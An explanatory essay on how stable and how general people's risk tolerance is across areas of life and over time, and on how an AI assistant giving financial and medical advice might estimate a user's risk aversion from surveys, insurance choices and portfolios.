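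Across all the activities, 107 of 116 students had a clearly negative *b*, meaning they were less willing to do what they themselves considered risky. This included students who reported doing many risky things. Men reported taking more risk than women in most areas, but the weights they gave to risk and benefit did not differ significantly from women's. Weber and colleagues concluded that risk-taking varied between people, and between areas of life, mostly because the perceived risks and benefits varied.

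That conclusion is plausible, but the ratings can't establish it. Students rated activities with high benefits as less risky (an average correlation of −0.46), although in most of life bigger rewards come with bigger risks. They may have decided whether they liked an activity and then rated both its risk and its benefit to match. If so, the perceptions would partly result from the willingness they are supposed to explain.

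Even after accounting for perception, an assistant could not use a person's attitude toward risk in one area to predict it in another. Almost everyone's *b* was negative or close to zero in every area, but its size in one area was not significantly correlated with its size in another. The lack of a significant correlation may be partly because each estimate came from only ten items. Still, knowing that the woman dislikes what she perceives as risk would tell the assistant little, since nearly everybody does.

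### One general question against several specific ones

The German household survey behind the 0–10 question also asks people to rate their willingness to take risks in driving, financial matters, sports and leisure, career and health. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) analyzed the answers of about 22,000 adults. Ratings for any two areas typically correlated at around 0.5, far higher than most of the Ohio figures. A single underlying dimension accounted for about 60% of the variation in the six ratings (these five and the 0–10 question), compared with 17% if the ratings were unrelated.

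Some of this agreement probably comes from the near-identical wording and shared scale, but Dohmen and colleagues also checked the ratings against what people did. The table shows the best predictor of each behavior, after adjusting for age, sex, height, parents' education, income and wealth. The increases are relative, so a 34% increase would raise a 30% chance to about 40%.

| Behavior | Best predictor | Increase in its probability when that rating is one standard deviation higher |
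|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household owns stocks | Financial matters | 34% |
| Takes part in sport | Sports and leisure | 22% |
| Is self-employed | Career | 43% |
| Smokes | Health | 20% |

The question about the matching area was the best predictor of each behavior. But only the general question predicted all four, which is hard to explain if people have only separate attitudes toward different risks. The specific questions may also seem more predictive than they are. A smoker who rates his willingness to take risks with his health is likely to think of his smoking, so his answer may partly reflect the behavior it appears to predict.

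Dohmen and colleagues also asked people how much of €100,000 they would put into an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value, a question much closer to what an assistant learns from conversations about investing. The answers predicted who owned stocks, but not who smoked or was self-employed. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports a similar pattern for laboratory tasks, whose results matched people's financial decisions well but were largely unrelated to their other decisions. To predict a user's choice about the ridge, an assistant would therefore do better with one general self-rating than with a careful estimate of the user's attitude to investment gambles.

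### Choices with real money

All of this evidence rests on what people say about themselves, whereas insurance records show what they chose. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, studied households' choices of deductible (the part of a claim that the household pays itself) in three kinds of auto and home insurance.

A household that pays $30 a year to lower its deductible by $250, and makes a claim one year in twenty, gets back an average of $12.50 a year. Its willingness to pay the extra implies a minimum γ. Each deductible a household picks implies a range for γ in this way, and the ranges should overlap if the household has the same γ for all its choices. Barseghyan and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that each household had a single γ. Many households appeared more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

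The test assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim. If the household in the example believed that it would claim one year in eight, the protection would seem worth $31.25, and it could pay $30 without being risk averse. A household that overestimates its chance of a burst pipe and underestimates its chance of a car accident could therefore show the same pattern as one that tolerates the two risks differently.

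Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences*, tested something less demanding, whether employees who took more risk than their coworkers in one choice also did so in others. They studied 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an American aluminum producer that had just introduced a new set of benefits. Each employee chose a level of health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of the contributions to a workplace retirement account, or 401(k), to put into the safest funds.

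Employees who chose more cover in one kind of insurance generally chose more in others. The rank correlation was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance, 0.40 between health and drug insurance, and 0.23 between health and short-term disability insurance. An employee's other five choices explained about 23% of the variation in health plan choices, while age, sex, pay and other personal details explained less than 4%. Adjusting for how likely employees were to need each kind of cover lowered the correlations only slightly.

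Retirement investing was the exception, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.06 with the insurance choices. The five insurance choices together explained 0.4% of the variation in how employees invested, while personal details explained 4.3%. Inattention may partly explain the weak correlations, since the link with health insurance was a little stronger among older and better-paid employees and those who adjusted their portfolios. But the link was weak even in these groups.

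Correlations are low partly because of the options on offer. If nearly everyone prefers full dental cover at the price charged, the dental choice can't separate cautious people from very cautious ones. To gauge this effect, Einav and colleagues compared employees' health plan choices in 2003 and 2004, before and after the company redesigned the plans. The same person's choices about the same risk, a year apart, correlated at only 0.20. Compared with that, the correlations between different kinds of insurance are high, but the 0.06 between health insurance and investing is still low.

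### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Barseghyan and colleagues tested whether a household's γ stays the same across kinds of risk, and Einav and colleagues tested whether people's ranking relative to one another does. If every household's γ were twice as high for its home as for its car, every household would fail the first test, but they would pass the second because their ranking would be exactly the same.

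In the Alcoa data, how consistent employees' risk tolerance appears depends on the model's assumptions. Einav and colleagues first tested whether a single level of risk aversion (γ) could explain all six of an employee's choices. It could for only 5% or 8% of employees (the paper gives both figures). The share rose to about 30% when they allowed a separate adjustment for each kind of choice, the same for all employees, to account for shared tendencies such as underestimating medical bills.

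Even this may overstate the evidence for a shared attitude to risk. After the adjustments, a single γ could explain all five insurance choices for 38% of employees, but 26% of employees had picked the safest option every time. They may all be very risk-averse, or they may have followed a rule such as "take the best cover." For about 70% of employees, no single γ could explain all six choices, even with the adjustments.

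The size of the stakes matters too. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. Households kept their rank in risk tolerance between choices with stakes of similar size, but not between choices with very different stakes. A high deductible on the woman's phone insurance would therefore be weak evidence of what she wants to do with $80,000, although both are decisions about money.

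### A general trait or separate attitudes?

The strongest evidence that people have separate attitudes toward different risks is the weak link between choices that seem closely related. Retirement investing and insurance both concern money, and the Alcoa employees chose both through the same employer. If willingness to take risks were mainly one trait, these choices should have been more strongly related.

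Yet the data don't fit completely separate attitudes either, including some of the data that Weber and colleagues used to argue for them. They classified 116 students as risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking in each of five areas, counting students as averse or seeking only if they scored more than one standard deviation from the mean. Most students were therefore neutral in most areas, which helps explain the result Weber and colleagues stressed, that none was averse in all five and only four were seeking in all five. Only two students were averse in one area and seeking in another, whereas about 33 would have been expected if the five attitudes were unrelated. Weber and colleagues had picked students to cover the full range of total scores, which makes people look more consistent than they are, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2 and 33.

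The general factor that Frey and colleagues found in their 39 measures also suggests that tolerance for one kind of risk partly predicts tolerance for another. Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2022) found in *Beyond money* that people's risk preferences in both economic and non-economic contexts predicted their financial decisions. The most likely explanation is that people have a weak general disposition toward risk and stronger attitudes to particular kinds of risk. People who are bold in one area are seldom timid in another, but they are often average.

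### How far to move the estimate

If scores follow a bell curve, the best guess for how far a person is from average in a second area is their distance from average in the first, multiplied by the correlation between the two. Suppose the assistant has placed the woman one standard deviation above average for investing, bolder than 84% of people. The table shows the resulting estimates for other areas.

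| Correlation between the areas | Where it comes from | Best guess: bolder than | Chance that she is more cautious than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Investing and health habits (Weber and colleagues); retirement investing and insurance (Einav and colleagues) | 52% of people | 48% |
| 0.25 | Investing and recreation (Weber and colleagues) | 60% of people | 40% |
| 0.5 | Self-ratings for two areas on the same scale (Dohmen and colleagues) | 69% of people | 28% |

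The last row is too optimistic for an assistant that has only heard its user talk about stock funds, since she has not rated herself on any scale. For the ridge, 0.25 is a reasonable correlation to assume. The assistant should move its estimate about a quarter as far from the average as it did for investing, and expect to be wrong four times in ten about whether she is above or below average.

The assistant has less evidence about the operation, because none of these studies measured willingness to have surgery. A correlation of about 0.1 would be a cautious guess, and would predict that she is bolder about surgery than 54% of people. That difference is too small to justify recommending surgery over physiotherapy, so the assistant should give almost no weight to what she said about her savings when advising her about the knee.

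## How much does a person's risk tolerance change over time?

Most people's risk tolerance stays roughly the same relative to other people's for ten years or more. Their answers to questions about risk vary much more, mostly because of random error. A financial crisis can also make a whole group of people more cautious at once.

Suppose the woman with $80,000 rates her willingness to take risks at 6 out of 10 in March and at 4 in September. The drop could be random error, perhaps because she thought of a good investment in March and a cycling accident in September. It could be temporary, such as a fright that follows a week of bad news and wears off by November. Or she may have become more cautious for good. An assistant should average the two answers if the drop is error, wait before moving any money if it is temporary, and discard the old score if it is permanent.

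### Why two answers are not enough

Two rounds of a survey give only one retest correlation, which can't show how much of the inconsistency is error and how much is change. A third round helps because error and change affect the correlations differently. Random error lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same amount, however far apart they are, while lasting change builds up over time. Let ρ be the measure's reliability and *s* the correlation between people's true tolerance in one round and the next. If the rounds are equally spaced and change builds up at a steady rate, then:

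Correlation between neighboring rounds = ρ × s

Correlation between the first and third rounds = ρ × s²

Dividing the second line by the first gives *s*. If both correlations are 0.5, *s* is 1 and all the inconsistency is error. If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.25 over the longer gap, *s* is 0.5, ρ is 1, and all the inconsistency is change.

*Stability and Change in Risk-Taking Propensity Across the Adult Life Span*, by Josef, Richter and colleagues, uses data from the German household survey behind the 0–10 question. People's general self-ratings correlated at 0.45 between 2004 and 2009, 0.53 between 2009 and 2014, and 0.47 over all ten years. With the two five-year correlations averaged to 0.49, *s* is 0.96 and ρ is about 0.51. By this calculation, people's true tolerance hardly changed in five years, and about half of the variation in their answers was noise.

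*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) applied a more elaborate version of this method to up to 15 years of data from a Dutch household survey. The method uses people's older answers to isolate the part of last year's answer that persists, then estimates how much of that part carries over to this year. Error made up more than 30% of the variation in measured risk aversion. A statistical test rejected perfect stability, but true risk aversion changed so slowly that Salamanca considers it stable over a few years.

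Both calculations can count a temporary change in risk tolerance as measurement error. If a bad year at work makes someone more cautious in 2009 and the effect is gone by 2014, surveys five years apart will show one unusual answer, just as they would if she had misread the question. To distinguish temporary changes from error, researchers need some measurements taken close together and others taken far apart.

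People's choices about risk can shift within an hour. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, had 97 economics students in Bari choose among lotteries, practice for 24 unpaid rounds with real dice, and choose again. In the two simplest tasks, the students' choices before and after practice correlated at less than 0.55. In the price-list tasks, students who had misrecorded their practice results were more likely to become more cautious. They may have been reacting to confusion about the task rather than to a change in mood or character.

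### What 358 measures show

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated error and change together, using 74,264 retest correlations from 579,114 people over intervals of up to 20 years. Their model has three parameters:

Retest correlation after *t* years = ρ × [1 − c × (1 − kᵗ)]

As before, ρ is reliability. *c* is the share of the true differences between people that can change, and the rest is permanent. *k* is how much of the changeable part carries over from one year to the next. If *k* is close to 0, that part comes and goes within months, and if it is close to 1, people change slowly over decades. Moods that last only hours or days still count as error and lower ρ.

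For example, if ρ is 0.61, *c* is 0.25 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives a retest correlation of 0.56 after one year, 0.48 after five and about 0.46 from ten years on. This fits the German figures about as well as the earlier calculation did, but it implies more change in the first few years and less error. Three rounds at five-year intervals can't show which account is right.

The table gives the reliabilities that Bagaïni and colleagues estimated.

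| Family of measures | Average reliability | 95% interval | Lowest and highest area of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | 0.52 (work) to 0.66 (recreation) |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.18 (ethics) to 0.91 (smoking) |
| Behavioral | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.21 (insurance) to 0.33 (investment) |

Self-ratings of risk tolerance were slightly less stable than the major personality traits. Behavioral measures were less reliable than mood questionnaires, even though moods are expected to vary.

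Correlations between repeated tests fell substantially as the time between tests grew. They fell less for behavioral measures, whose correlations were low to begin with. For self-ratings, the correlations were highest in middle age and lower among the young and the old. Josef and colleagues found the same pattern in Germany, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for people under 30, 0.4 to 0.6 in middle age, and 0.25 to 0.3 after 70. They suggest this is because people's bodies and social roles change most at the two ends of adult life. The woman is 52, about the age when an earlier self-rating is most likely to still hold.

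With a reliability of 0.61, if answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the random error in each has a standard deviation of about 1.25. Two answers from someone whose risk tolerance hasn't changed would then differ by 2 points or more about a quarter of the time, so her drop from 6 to 4 is weak evidence that her risk tolerance has changed.

### The same gamble, two years apart

Survey questions about gambles can be much noisier. The Health and Retirement Study, a large US survey, asked people in their fifties and early sixties to imagine choosing between a job that guaranteed their current family income for life and one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions changed the size of the cut, and the answers sorted people into categories of risk tolerance. Among the 693 people who answered in both 1992 and 1994, answers from the two years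 correlated at 0.27, and almost half the people landed in a different category the second time (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008, *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*).

Some of the error can recur every time a person answers the question. A man who hates changing jobs may refuse the new job in both years and so look consistently risk-averse. From 1998 the survey instead asked people to choose between two new jobs. If risk tolerance is fixed, it should affect answers to both versions, while a dislike of changing jobs should affect only answers to the original. Kimball and colleagues used this difference to separate true tolerance from the recurring error. They used changes in people's answers to the same version to estimate the error that arises anew each time.

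The estimates use the logarithm of 1/γ, which is higher for people who tolerate more risk. Its standard deviation across people was 1.76 before allowing for error in the answers and 0.73 after. The recurring error in the original question had a standard deviation of 0.73, and the fresh error had one of 1.39. In terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation), true tolerance accounted for about 18% of the differences in answers, recurring error for another 18%, and fresh error for 64%. Averaging repeated answers would reduce only the fresh error.

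The next table shows how much this changes the estimate of γ from a single answer to the newer version.

| Largest income cut the person would risk | γ if the answer were exact | Best estimate of γ after allowing for error |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses even a 10% cut | above 7.5 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 3.8 to 7.5 | 7.6 |
| 20% | 2.0 to 3.8 | 6.7 |
| One third | 1.0 to 2.0 | 6.0 |
| One half | 0.31 to 1.0 | 5.1 |
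| Three quarters | below 0.31 | 4.0 |

Someone who gives the boldest answer is probably only somewhat less risk-averse than average. Taken literally, the answer implies that they are close to indifferent to risk, but very few people are, and many answer carelessly.

Kimball and colleagues assumed that a person's true risk tolerance never changes, so they counted any real change between surveys as error. If Salamanca is right about how slowly tolerance changes, then over two years this exaggerates the error only slightly.

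### Growing older

Older people report less willingness to take risks. In the German survey, their general self-rating fell by an average of 0.17 points per decade of age, and by 0.23 points between the ages of 20 and 30. Josef and colleagues found broadly the same decline when they followed the same people for up to ten years. They did not have to rely only on comparing people of different ages, which can mislead because older people grew up in different times and the biggest risk-takers may have died young. The main exception to the decline was driving, where people became more willing to take risks, perhaps because they felt more skilled.

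The average decline of 0.17 points per decade is tiny compared with the error in a single answer, so an assistant can almost ignore it. Individual people changed much more than the average did. In Josef and colleagues' model, the average change over ten years for a man of about 42 is almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation of individual changes is about 1.1 points. Some men became bolder and others more cautious, and these changes canceled out in the average.

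People who became more cautious in one area of life also tended to become more cautious in others (the changes correlated at 0.42 to 0.72). But changes in income were unrelated to changes in risk tolerance. An assistant therefore shouldn't infer from a raise that its user has become more risk tolerant, though the raise could increase her risk capacity.

### The crash of 2008

Average risk tolerance can fall during a financial crisis. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2017), in *Time Varying Risk Aversion*, surveyed 666 clients of a large Italian bank in the summer of 2007 and again in June 2009. The share who wanted no financial risk, even if that meant low returns, rose from 16% to 43%. On average, the clients valued a 50% chance of winning €10,000 at about €4,030 in 2007 and €2,790 in 2009.

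Random error can't explain a shift this large in an average. Losses can't explain it either, because the 295 clients who had lost no money became just as cautious as the others. Government employees and pensioners also became just as cautious, although their incomes were fairly safe. Greater pessimism about stocks can't be the whole explanation, because the question about the gamble stated the odds.

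Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear had made the bank's clients more cautious. They showed some students a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel* and then asked about similar gambles. The students who watched it would give up 27% more money to avoid a gamble than those who did not, and the whole difference came from students who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that fear can raise measured risk aversion without any change in a person's finances, but it doesn't show that fear changed the bank's clients or how long the effect lasts. The clients were surveyed only twice, the second time just months after the market's low point, so their caution could have been temporary or lasting.

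After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, clients who said they had become more averse to risk sold an average of 5.2% of their risky assets a month, compared with 2.1% for the others, though this difference was only marginally significant.

Other surveys found less change. Guiso and colleagues discuss one by Martin Weber and others (2013) of online brokerage customers in England, who took less investment risk between September 2008 and March 2009 while their stated risk attitudes stayed the same. Guiso and colleagues think these attitudes didn't change because the survey began when the crisis was already under way, so the starting scores may already have been low. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reported on a study in the *Journal of Financial Planning* in which average risk tolerance scores varied little from month to month despite large swings in stock prices. Individual changes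 in opposite directions can cancel out in a monthly average, but a jump like the one in Italy would still be visible. An assistant shouldn't assume that every market fall makes its users more cautious, but it should check after a severe one.

### A lifetime of markets, and disasters

Bad markets may also affect people for decades. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel calculated the average stock return over each US household head's lifetime, using the data to determine how much weight to give recent years. In an early version of the results, which Gorman (2009) summarizes in *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, households whose experienced returns were at the 90th percentile were about 10.6 percentage points more likely to own stocks than those at the 10th percentile. They also kept 5.7 percentage points more of their liquid assets in stocks.

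Recent years mattered most. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the 2008 crash had a weight of 6.7%. That year's return was about 44 percentage points below the long-run average, so it lowered this person's experienced return by about 3 points (6.7% of 44). The weight falls to 3.8% by the time the person is 40 and 1.7% by 60. Malmendier and Nagel estimated that the crash would initially make 30-year-olds about 6 percentage points less likely to own stocks and 60-year-olds about 3 points less likely. Only about 20% of 30-year-olds owned stocks at the time.

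These results may reflect risk perception as much as risk tolerance. Malmendier and Nagel did not try to separate the two, and the published version of *Depression Babies* reports that people with poor experience of stocks were also more pessimistic about future returns. Bad returns on either stocks or bonds put people off that asset but not the other, whereas a general fall in risk tolerance should have made them wary of both. If the woman avoids stocks because she remembers 2008, the assistant should first ask what returns she expects from them.

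Disasters and violence have made some people more willing to take risks and others less. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* used surveys of the same people before and after the 2011 earthquake in eastern Japan, and the changes it found were persistent, according to Salamanca. Men in the hardest-hit places became more willing to take risks. But in rural Indonesia, Cameron and Shah (2015) found that people who had recently been through a flood or an earthquake were more risk-averse. Studies of violence also disagree. People exposed to it were more risk-seeking in Burundi (Voors and others, 2012) but more risk-averse in Kenya (Jakiela and Ozier, 2019). The events, people and measures all differed, so the assistant can't tell from these studies which way to adjust its estimate when a user mentions surviving a disaster.

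### How quickly a stored profile goes out of date

Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, reviews this research and suggests thinking of a person's risk tolerance as a range of values around an average. Stress, emotion or tiredness can move her away from her average for a while, and aging or a crisis can move the average itself. This fits the evidence better than a single fixed value does. It also means that an accurate answer about her risk tolerance can be a poor guide to what she usually wants. For example, on the evening of a market crash she may correctly report how much risk she is willing to take that evening, but later regret a decision based on her answer.

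The formula from Bagaïni and colleagues roughly estimates how quickly a self-rating stored by an assistant becomes less useful. The table uses the same illustrative values as before (ρ = 0.61, *c* = 0.25, *k* = 0.7).

| Age of the stored self-rating | Correlation with the person's true tolerance today | Share of today's differences between people that it explains |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0.78 | 61% |
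| 1 year | 0.72 | 52% |
| 5 years | 0.62 | 38% |
| 10 years | 0.59 | 35% |

A new self-rating fails to capture 39% of the differences between people, which is more than it loses over the next ten years. A new behavioral measure with a reliability of 0.25 would correlate at only 0.50 with the disposition it is meant to capture, a weaker correlation than a ten-year-old self-rating has with the disposition it was meant to capture.

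The table covers only how people rank relative to each other, not shifts in the average. After a shift like the one in Italy, a profile from 2007 might still identify the bolder clients but overstate how much risk nearly every client wanted. An assistant could ask users again soon after a crash and once more several months later. If their answers return to their earlier level, the caution was probably temporary. An assistant that had replaced the old scores immediately might have advised those users to sell when prices were near their lowest.

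## Can risk tolerance be worked out from a person's choices?

Software can estimate γ from a person's choices, but only by assuming what she believed about the odds, which options she considered and what kind of mistakes she makes. If an assumption is wrong, the estimate will be too, and observing more choices often won't reveal the error. This matters because choices are the evidence an assistant can most easily see. The woman with $80,000 may never have said how she feels about risk, but her accounts record years of financial decisions.

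### From choices to γ

In the Holt–Laury list, the point where a person switches from the safer option to the riskier one gives a range for γ. For other kinds of choices, software can try many values of γ and keep the one that makes the observed choices most probable.

The inference has to allow for error, because people contradict themselves. Suppose the woman compares the earlier gamble, an even chance of ending with $50,000 or $100,000, with three sure amounts. She prefers the gamble to $60,000, $65,000 to the gamble, and the gamble to $67,000. No value of γ fits all three choices, since anyone who prefers $65,000 to the gamble should also prefer $67,000 to it.

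The usual solution is the logit formula. It makes people more likely to choose an option the better it is for them, but never certain to:

Probability of choosing the gamble = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G − A)/d))

Here *A* is the sure amount on offer, and *G*, which depends on γ, is the sure amount she would judge as good as the gamble. The size of her errors, in dollars, is *d*. If *G* equals *A*, she is equally likely to choose either. If *d* is $4,000 and *G* is $4,000 higher than *A*, she takes the gamble 73% of the time.

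The table gives the probability of each of her choices when *d* is $4,000. Multiplying across a row gives the last column.

| γ | Gamble over $60,000 | $65,000 over gamble | Gamble over $67,000 | All three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 19% | 72% | 13% |
| 2 | 84% | 40% | 48% | 16% |
| 3 | 69% | 61% | 28% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 11% | 4% |

The best estimate of γ is just under 2, but 1 and 3 fit her choices almost as well. More choices would help distinguish these values. Thirty in the same pattern would be about 8 times as probable with a γ of 2 as with a γ of 1, and 20 times as probable as with a γ of 3.

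The answer also depends on *d*, which the software usually has to estimate from the same choices. If *d* were $20,000, every value in the last column would be between 11% and 15%, and the software could learn almost nothing about her γ from her three choices.

### Why the answer is not unique

The logit example states the odds, but real investors have to form their own beliefs about them. The economist Robert Merton worked out how much of her wealth an investor with a given γ should put in stocks:

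Stock share = expected excess return / (γ × variance)

The excess return is how much more she expects to earn each year from stocks than from a safe account. The variance is the square of the volatility, so a volatility of 18% gives 0.0324.

Suppose an investor keeps half her wealth in stocks, and the variance of stock returns is 0.0324. If she expects an excess return of 5%, her risk aversion, γ, is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.0324), or about 3.1. If she expects 3%, γ is about 1.9, even though her account looks the same.

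Watching her for longer doesn't necessarily help. The rule depends only on the ratio of the expected excess return to γ, so someone who always expects a 40% lower excess return and has a 40% lower γ will hold the same share of stocks as she does at every level of volatility. An assistant could ask what return she expects, which would help more than another ten years of account statements. The insurance choices described earlier also fail to separate expectations from risk tolerance.

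Costs affect the estimate too. Cha, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data*, use a version of this rule that subtracts costs from the expected return. If the investor who expects 5% pays 1% a year to hold her stocks, her γ is about 2.5, but software that ignores the cost will estimate it at 3.1. Cha and colleagues proved that software can recover both γ and the costs from the investor's portfolios under sufficiently varied market conditions. However, the proof assumes that the expected returns and risks are known, and the account doesn't contain that information. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered costs accurately but could only partly identify a preference for ethical investments.

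Limits on what people can hold also hide differences in their γ. At a 5% excess return, anyone with a γ below about 1.5 would like to borrow money to buy more stocks. If they can't borrow, they will all hold 100% stocks, and their portfolios will look identical.

The woman with $80,000 in savings is at the other extreme. Under Merton's rule, anyone who expects stocks to beat a savings account even slightly should own some, so her stock share of zero implies an infinite γ. More likely, she has never opened a brokerage account or thinks of this money as her emergency fund.

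Habit can make the same kind of difference. Suppose another investor puts $40,000 in stocks and $60,000 in bonds, then ignores the account. If her stocks rise by half and her bonds stay flat, she has $60,000 in each. At an expected excess return of 5%, her implied γ has fallen from 3.9 to 3.1, although she has done nothing. Defaults cause a similar problem. If an employer's retirement plan puts half of everyone's contributions in stocks unless they object, a 50% share mostly reflects the employer's decision.

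Advice also influences people's choices. Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIJIANBENCH* that records of investors' behavior mix the preferences they began with, the advice they received and the market results that followed. An assistant could therefore learn from the effects of its own advice. If it guesses that the woman's γ is 3.1 and she follows its suggestion to put half her money in stocks, her new portfolio will appear to confirm the guess.

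### Preferences and mistakes

Each of these rival explanations concerns something an assistant could in principle find out, such as a belief or a fee. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a deeper ambiguity would remain even if an observer could perfectly predict a person's behavior.

People's behavior depends on both what they want and how they choose. The logit method assumes that people mostly choose what is best for them, with random slips. Without an assumption like this, any behavior is compatible with any preferences. For example, at least three explanations of the woman's savings account predict exactly the same behavior. She could dislike risk and choose sensibly, love risk and reliably pick the option she likes least, or have no preferences and follow a fixed rule that happens to lead to savings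 accounts.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle whether a woman is cautious or risk-loving. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe both the preferences and the way of choosing. The risk-loving woman who always picks the worst option needs a program about as long as the cautious woman who chooses sensibly, because reversing both the preferences and the way of choosing takes only a few extra instructions. The woman with no preferences needs one of the shortest programs, because it has to describe only her behavior.

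A realistic explanation would be longer because it would also have to specify her biases and their strengths. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally but don't prove it, and their results hold only for what they call reasonable programming languages.

No sensible adviser would conclude that the woman secretly loves risk. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people can rule out such explanations only because they share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake, and that those assumptions don't come from observation alone.

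The same ambiguity arises in ordinary cases, where the right assumption is less obvious. Suppose an investor sells all her stocks in a crash and buys them back a year later at a higher price. She may have panicked, in which case her calmer decisions are better evidence of her tolerance. Or she may have learned in the crash how little loss she can stand, in which case her earlier boldness was the mistake. Her trading record fits both explanations. An assistant could, for example, give more weight to decisions she made slowly or still endorses, but its designers would have to choose that rule, because it can't be derived from her trades. Using the logit formula also involves an assumption, that every departure from the best option is random.

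### Small bets and large ones

Many of the choices an assistant can see are small, such as buying phone insurance or a refundable train ticket. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows why such choices are a poor guide to large ones.

Refusing a small gamble can imply an implausibly high γ. If the woman, whose wealth is $80,000, turns down a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, as many people would, the formula gives her a γ of at least 73. Under Merton's rule, with an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, she should then hold no more than about $1,700 in stocks. If her γ were 2, she should accept the toss for any prize above $100.25.

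A different utility formula wouldn't solve the problem. Rabin assumes only that people prefer more money to less and that each extra dollar is worth no more to them than the one before. Someone might refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, however rich she was. In expected utility theory, she refuses because the $11 she might gain is worth no more to her than the $10 she might lose, so a gained dollar is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much to her as a lost one.

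So when she is $21 richer (the distance from losing $10 to gaining $11), a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as before. She would refuse the same bet at her new level of wealth, so another $21 reduces the value of a dollar by at least another eleventh. After a hundred such steps she is $2,100 richer, and a dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was at the start. Someone for whom the value of a dollar fell that quickly would turn down almost any large gamble, however good.

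Rabin worked out what several refusals would imply. All the bets have even odds.

| If she always refuses this bet | She must also refuse this one |
|---|---|
| Lose $100 or gain $101 | Lose $10,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $100 or gain $110 | Lose $1,000 or gain any amount |
| Lose $1,000 or gain $1,050 | Lose $20,000 or gain any amount |

The table is for someone who would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth, but the argument also works for someone who would refuse it only up to a certain level. For example, if someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then with $340,000 she would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

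Almost nobody would refuse such a bet, so people must have some other reason for avoiding small risks. Rabin's main candidate is loss aversion. People judge a bet by what they might gain or lose from where they are now, and losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. They also tend to consider each bet separately. Someone might therefore refuse a single bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200, but accept a hundred such bets together, which have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money overall.

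Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, summarizes a defense of expected utility by Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that the absurd results arise only if people apply the utility formula to their total wealth, not to their income. This may rescue the theory, but it doesn't help the assistant much, because if the woman judges the coin toss as income and her savings as wealth, the assistant can't use a γ estimated from one to decide what to do about the other.

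More flexible theories of choice don't automatically avoid the problem either. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to them. An assistant would do better to rely on past decisions with stakes similar to the new one's, as the earlier insurance findings also suggest.

### Learning from whole portfolios

Robo-advisers, programs that manage investments, can avoid the problem of small stakes by learning from a client's choice of a whole portfolio. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) presents one that each month either picks the client's portfolio or has the client pick it. Picking takes up the client's time, which the paper values at about $30 a month for an average account of $37,500.

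The program converts each portfolio the client picks into a level of risk aversion, much as in the Merton example, and averages the results. It keeps separate averages for markets with low, medium and high volatility, because people's risk aversion may vary with the market. In the main tests, the program collected at most five answers for each kind of market.

The tests used simulated clients who made large mistakes. A client whose true γ was about 10 might choose as if it were anything from 4 to 16. Even so, within two years the program served its clients almost as well as one that had known their γ from the start.

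In this simulation, the program's advice could be nearly as good as possible even while its estimate of γ was rough. For the client in the example, the average of five answers would still have an error with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The program would need nearly 5,000 answers to estimate her γ to the nearest 0.2 with 95% confidence.

Alsabah and colleagues assumed that the program has a correct model of the market, that clients choose as if they used the same model, and that clients' mistakes cancel out on average. But a real client may be consistently more pessimistic about returns than the model. If she expects an excess return of 3% and her risk aversion (γ) is 1.9, a program that uses 5% will settle on a γ of 3.1, and each further answer will reduce the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

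*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, 2026), a newer proposal, deals with beliefs more directly. The program first tells the client its market outlook. It then shows her investments one at a time, and she rates how well each suits her. It can describe each investment by its possible gains and losses and their odds. Wang and Wong proved that the program can work out her risk aversion exactly if her ratings contain no error and she also says whether each investment is too cautious or too bold. If her ratings contain errors, the program still becomes more and more likely to suggest something she will accept.

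The client can give these ratings before any money is at stake. However, the method works only if she judges the investments by the program's outlook. If she privately thinks this outlook is too optimistic, her doubts will again look like risk aversion. The results are also mathematical, and Wang and Wong did not test the system on real clients.

### Ten real investors

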